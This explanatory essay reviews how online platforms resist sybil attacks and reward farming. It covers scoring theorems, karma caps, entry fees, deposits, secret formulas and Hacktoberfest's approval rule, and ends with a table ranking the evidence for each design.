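*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no scoring rule can both respond to votes and resist fake accounts if it treats all accounts alike.

Suppose Ann and Bob each vote for Carol, and nobody votes for Ann or Bob. Any rule that rewards votes puts Carol first. Bob then opens three fake accounts and has two of them vote for the third. These accounts now have the same pattern of votes as Ann, Bob and Carol, so a rule based only on who voted for whom has to give the third fake account the same score as Carol. Bob now controls an account tied for first place, although no other person has voted for it.

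Bob could do this on a site of any size by copying the whole pattern of votes. Giving everyone the same score would stop him, but it would also make votes pointless. Copying a whole site takes many accounts, but *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), gives a stronger version of the result, in which no such rule is safe even if an attacker can add only one account.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that the theorem sets a very strict standard. A rule fails if fake accounts can ever improve anyone's rank, but a site may be satisfied with a rule that lets fake accounts gain very little.

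A site can also avoid the problem by treating accounts differently. Hopcroft and Sheldon describe a method that can begin with a set of trusted accounts. A random walk starts at a trusted account, follows endorsements at random and occasionally goes back to the start. An account's score is the chance that the walk reaches it before going back. If Ann is the trusted member in the example, the walk can reach Carol but not Bob's fake accounts.

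Accounts can't raise their own scores under this method by endorsing others. Under PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, two pages can often triple or quadruple their scores by linking only to each other.

However, someone has to choose the trusted accounts. An honest newcomer scores zero, like a fake account, if no trusted member has endorsed them directly or through others. Steemit also gave some accounts more influence than others, but it weighted votes by tokens, so people could buy that influence.

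### Caps, hidden scores and daily limits

Slashdot capped karma at 50 and later replaced the number with a word, such as "Good" or "Excellent". An account at the cap gains nothing from more points, and hiding the number makes it harder to compete for the highest score. These changes should discourage people who farm for status. They do little to stop people who farm just enough karma to post or vote, since those people can stop at the cap and start on another account.

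Nobody seems to have measured whether Slashdot's changes reduced farming. The changes may have discouraged good contributors, because a cap gives the best contributors the same score as many others, and Jiang's model of Stack Overflow suggests that people answer questions mainly for recognition.

Daily limits restrict how fast an account can earn. Stack Overflow, for example, normally lets users gain no more than 200 points a day from votes. But a farm can get around such limits by using more accounts. Some members of r/CryptoCurrency used second accounts to get around its karma cap. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, explains that limits on each account work only if accounts cost something.

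Prost suggests basing limits on how long people need to do the work. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a 7,000-word paper takes about 29 minutes, so a review submitted five minutes after someone first opens the paper probably isn't based on a full reading. This is only a warning sign, because honest people skim too, and a bot could avoid triggering it by waiting half an hour.

Diminishing returns, where each extra point earns less than the last, can make fake accounts more attractive, just as tea.xyz's logarithmic scale rewarded people for publishing many packages. Suppose a site pays each account the square root of its points in dollars. One account with 100 points earns $10. A farm that spreads the same points evenly over 25 accounts earns $2 on each, or $50. If each account costs $1 to open, the farm's profit is $25, compared with $9 from one account. If each costs $5,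 the farm profits most from a single account.

### Points that users can't sell

A site can also ban users from transferring their points. Ordinary Reddit karma can't be transferred, but sellers still offer accounts that have it, so the ban makes farming less convenient but doesn't remove the profit.

A ban on trading reward points can be hard to enforce. Moons worked only on Reddit at first, but members soon found a way to trade them. A ban also hurts honest contributors, because they can't turn their points into money.

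A site might pay people in tokens but keep their voting power separate. Prost proposes a currency that people can transfer and a reputation that they can't. This would stop people from buying votes by buying tokens, as they could on Steemit, though they could still bribe voters. Farms would still have a reason to earn the currency.

### Delayed payments and deposits

If a site waits before paying, as Steemit and Reddit did, it has time to catch a farm and can keep the money.

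A longer payout delay helps only if the site keeps finding farms during the extra time. In the University of Zurich's experiment, Reddit caught most of the fake accounts within two weeks and none after that. If those accounts had been earning tokens, extending the delay beyond two weeks might have made no difference.

Prost recommends holding a reward until the slowest useful evidence arrives. For a scientific review, this might mean waiting to see whether other researchers cite the paper. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* suggests a similar delay for social media rewards, until a post's popularity is clear. Honest people would have to wait too, and their tokens might lose value in the meantime. The delay may hardly affect a farm with many accounts of different ages, because some of them will always be due for payment.

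A deposit makes people risk their own money. Suppose a farm expects to make $10 from each account, and the site catches one farmed account in five. The farm loses money on average only if the deposit is more than $50. If the site also wrongly punishes 1% of honest users, they lose their deposits too.

Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit requires a central authority to decide who has broken the rules, and people may not trust that authority. Prost designed a system in which reviewers risk some of their reputation on each judgement. In simulations, the system rarely settled whether criticism was justified, because the evidence was seldom available. A site would have the same difficulty judging a post that is mediocre but not clearly spam.

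Two of Farcaster's reward schemes, DEGEN and MOXIE, encouraged people to lock up tokens, yet their developers still reported farming, according to *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*. But locking up tokens is a weaker deterrent than a deposit that people lose for spam, since people normally get locked tokens back. In MOXIE, locking up more tokens also increased a user's rewards, which favored people who already owned a lot.

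The best evidence on penalties is still the survey about imaginary tokens, and nobody in it was running a farm.

### What Farcaster's fee shows

Farcaster charges each account an annual fee for storing its posts. A farm has to pay the fee for every account it runs, while most people pay for only one.

Farcaster charged $7 for an account when the network opened to the public in October 2023, then cut the fee to $5 that December, $3 in January 2024 and $2 in August 2024. None of the cuts brought a clear rise in sign-ups. If the $7 fee had been keeping out many farms, some should have joined as it fell, although a small rise in sign-ups would be hard to see among the much larger jumps around token launches.

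The size of the rewards may explain why the fee mattered so little. The median recipient in the DEGEN developers' scheme got $111, so even $7 was a small price for an account that qualified. The median recipient of Farcaster's own reward got $1, which doesn't cover a $2 fee. Many accounts get nothing, so someone running a farm would have to consider the chance of qualifying as well as the size of the reward.

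A much higher fee might deter farms, but it would also keep out people with little money. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a dollar matters 100 times as much to poor members as to rich ones. A fee high enough to stop rich members from cheating and rejoining would then be too high for poor members. Sharing the fees among existing members would return some of the money, but people who stay only briefly would still lose money.

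### Should a site publish its scoring formula?

Farcaster used a secret formula to choose who received its weekly USDC reward. A co-founder said the secrecy was meant to make farming harder. MOXIE's developers published their formula, which added up a user's posts, replies and locked-up tokens, each with a set weight, so anyone could work out which activity earned the most and do more of it.

*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* compares the USDC and MOXIE rewards using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and close to 1 when one person receives almost everything. It was 0.86 for USDC and 0.92 for MOXIE. The study suggests that MOXIE's published formula made its rewards more unequal by letting people plan their activity around it.

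The schemes also differed in more than secrecy. MOXIE's formula directly rewarded people for owning tokens, and Farcaster paid nobody more than $300 a week. MOXIE also ran for about 30 weeks, while the data cover less than three months of Farcaster's scheme, so the gap between regular and occasional recipients had more time to grow under MOXIE.

Inequality in earnings doesn't measure farming. Suppose nine honest users earn $10 each and a farm earns $910 on one account. The Gini coefficient is 0.81. If the farm spreads its earnings evenly over 91 accounts, every account earns $10 and the coefficient falls to zero, but the farm still takes 91% of the money.

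The study also reports that newcomers made up 48% of the recipients of Farcaster's reward in an average week, compared with 7.6% for MOXIE. This too may partly reflect the schemes' ages, since a new scheme has few previous recipients. The newcomers' share of DEGEN rewards fell from 59% in April 2024 to about 16% that summer. Newcomers may also be farm accounts.

Secrecy makes a scheme less accountable because users can't check whether the company scored them correctly or favoured its friends. A farm may even learn more about a secret formula than an honest user with one account can. It could make half its accounts reply more and the other half post more, then compare their weekly payments.

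tea.xyz's secret formula didn't prevent the flood on npm, because people knew that dependencies raised the score. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compares the reliance on secret algorithms to cryptography before the modern era, when people protected messages with improvised methods they didn't fully understand.

*Beyond Single-Tokenomics* suggests a compromise, in which a site changes its formula regularly and keeps some parts secret but lets outsiders audit others.

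### Scoring accounts by their weakest result

Prost assumes that cheats know the rules and looks for a formula that works anyway. The proposed system scores each account on several measures and uses only the lowest score.

Suppose an account scores 80 for votes, 50 for endorsements from outside its usual circle and 20 for its record over time. If a farm buys enough votes to raise the first score to 100, the account's average rises from 50 to about 57, but its lowest score stays at 20. If the reward depends on the lowest score, the farm gains nothing until it improves the account's record.

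This works only if the measures are hard to fake together. A farm could get several good scores at once by buying old, active accounts. Prost proves, in a simplified model, that if some mix of tricks raises every score by more than it costs, farms can keep gaining by doing more of it. If no such mix exists, an account can gain no more than the difference between its highest and lowest honest scores, which is 60 points in this example.

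Prost tested the idea with simulated data. Networks of fake accounts, groups that praised one another and floods of generated papers all lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. But honest accounts' ranks matched the quality of their work less closely. For example, a newcomer who writes excellent answers would score badly on a site that also measures a long-term record. Prost hasn't built the system, so nobody has tried it against real farms.

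### Letting people choose what to reward

A site can have a person approve each contribution before it earns anything. Hacktoberfest adopted this approach after a flood of spam.

The cloud computing company DigitalOcean started Hacktoberfest in 2014 to encourage people to contribute to open-source software every October. In 2020, participants could earn a T-shirt by submitting four pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Almost any public project on GitHub counted. Many participants sent trivial changes, such as an extra word in a project's description, and the projects' volunteer maintainers had to deal with them.

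Before the flood, a pull request generally counted unless a maintainer marked it as spam or invalid. On 3 October 2020, DigitalOcean changed the rule so that new requests counted only if the project had opted in and a maintainer had accepted them. People who sent junk to projects that hadn't opted in no longer earned anything, and maintainers no longer had to reject a request to stop it from counting.

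It is hard to say how much spam this prevented, because DigitalOcean changed both rules at once, a few days into the event, and had no comparison group. In 2023 it also replaced the T-shirts with digital rewards. The case shows that people will send junk for a prize with little resale value, so making points impossible to sell won't always stop them.

Approval takes reviewers' time. Review kept curl from paying for invented flaws, but its maintainers still had to read the reports. Hacktoberfest partly addressed this problem by letting projects stay out.

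The choice of reviewers also affects farming. DEGEN's developers based rewards on users' nominations, so farms could have their own accounts nominate one another. Moderators are harder to impersonate, but many already spend more than 20 hours a week on their forums.

*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps Reddit moderators find posts to praise. It predicts how well a community will receive a post and shows the prediction next to the actual response. The five moderators who tried it used differences between the two to find good posts that voters had overlooked. The moderators made the final choice of which posts to praise, so buying votes wouldn't guarantee a reward. The study didn't test whether the tool reduced farming or changed what people posted.

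### Which designs have the best evidence?

No published study seems to have randomly assigned one of these designs to some communities and then counted the farms. The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence that they reduce farming, which may differ from how well they work.

| Design | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval before payment | Reviewed schemes for programmers and stock writers brought in more work without clear signs of farming, while unreviewed packages flooded npm | The schemes differed in many other ways |
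| Penalties and deposits | A penalty made survey participants less willing to share false news | The tokens were imaginary |
| Delayed payment | Reddit caught most of the Zurich accounts within two weeks | The accounts weren't earning anything, and one team ran them all |
| Scoring by the weakest result | Fake accounts lost rank in simulations | Nobody has tried it on a real site |
| Secret formulas | Farcaster's rewards were less unequal than MOXIE's | Inequality doesn't measure gaming, and tea's secret formula didn't prevent a flood |
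| Entry fees | Cutting Farcaster's fee made little difference to sign-ups | This suggests small fees do little, and nobody has tested large ones |
| Daily limits and diminishing returns | Some r/CryptoCurrency members got around a cap with second accounts | The only evidence is of people avoiding the limit |
| Points that users can't sell | Farms already sell accounts with ordinary karma | Nobody has measured how much more farming there would be if users could sell the points |
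| Capped or hidden scores | None beyond Slashdot's decision to use them | Nobody measured the effect |

Some of the lower-ranked designs might work well together. A daily limit does little if farms can open more accounts for free, and a $2 fee is a weak deterrent when one account can earn $111. If a site charged $2 per account and let each new account earn no more than $1 in its first month, a farm would lose money on any account that didn't last into its second month.
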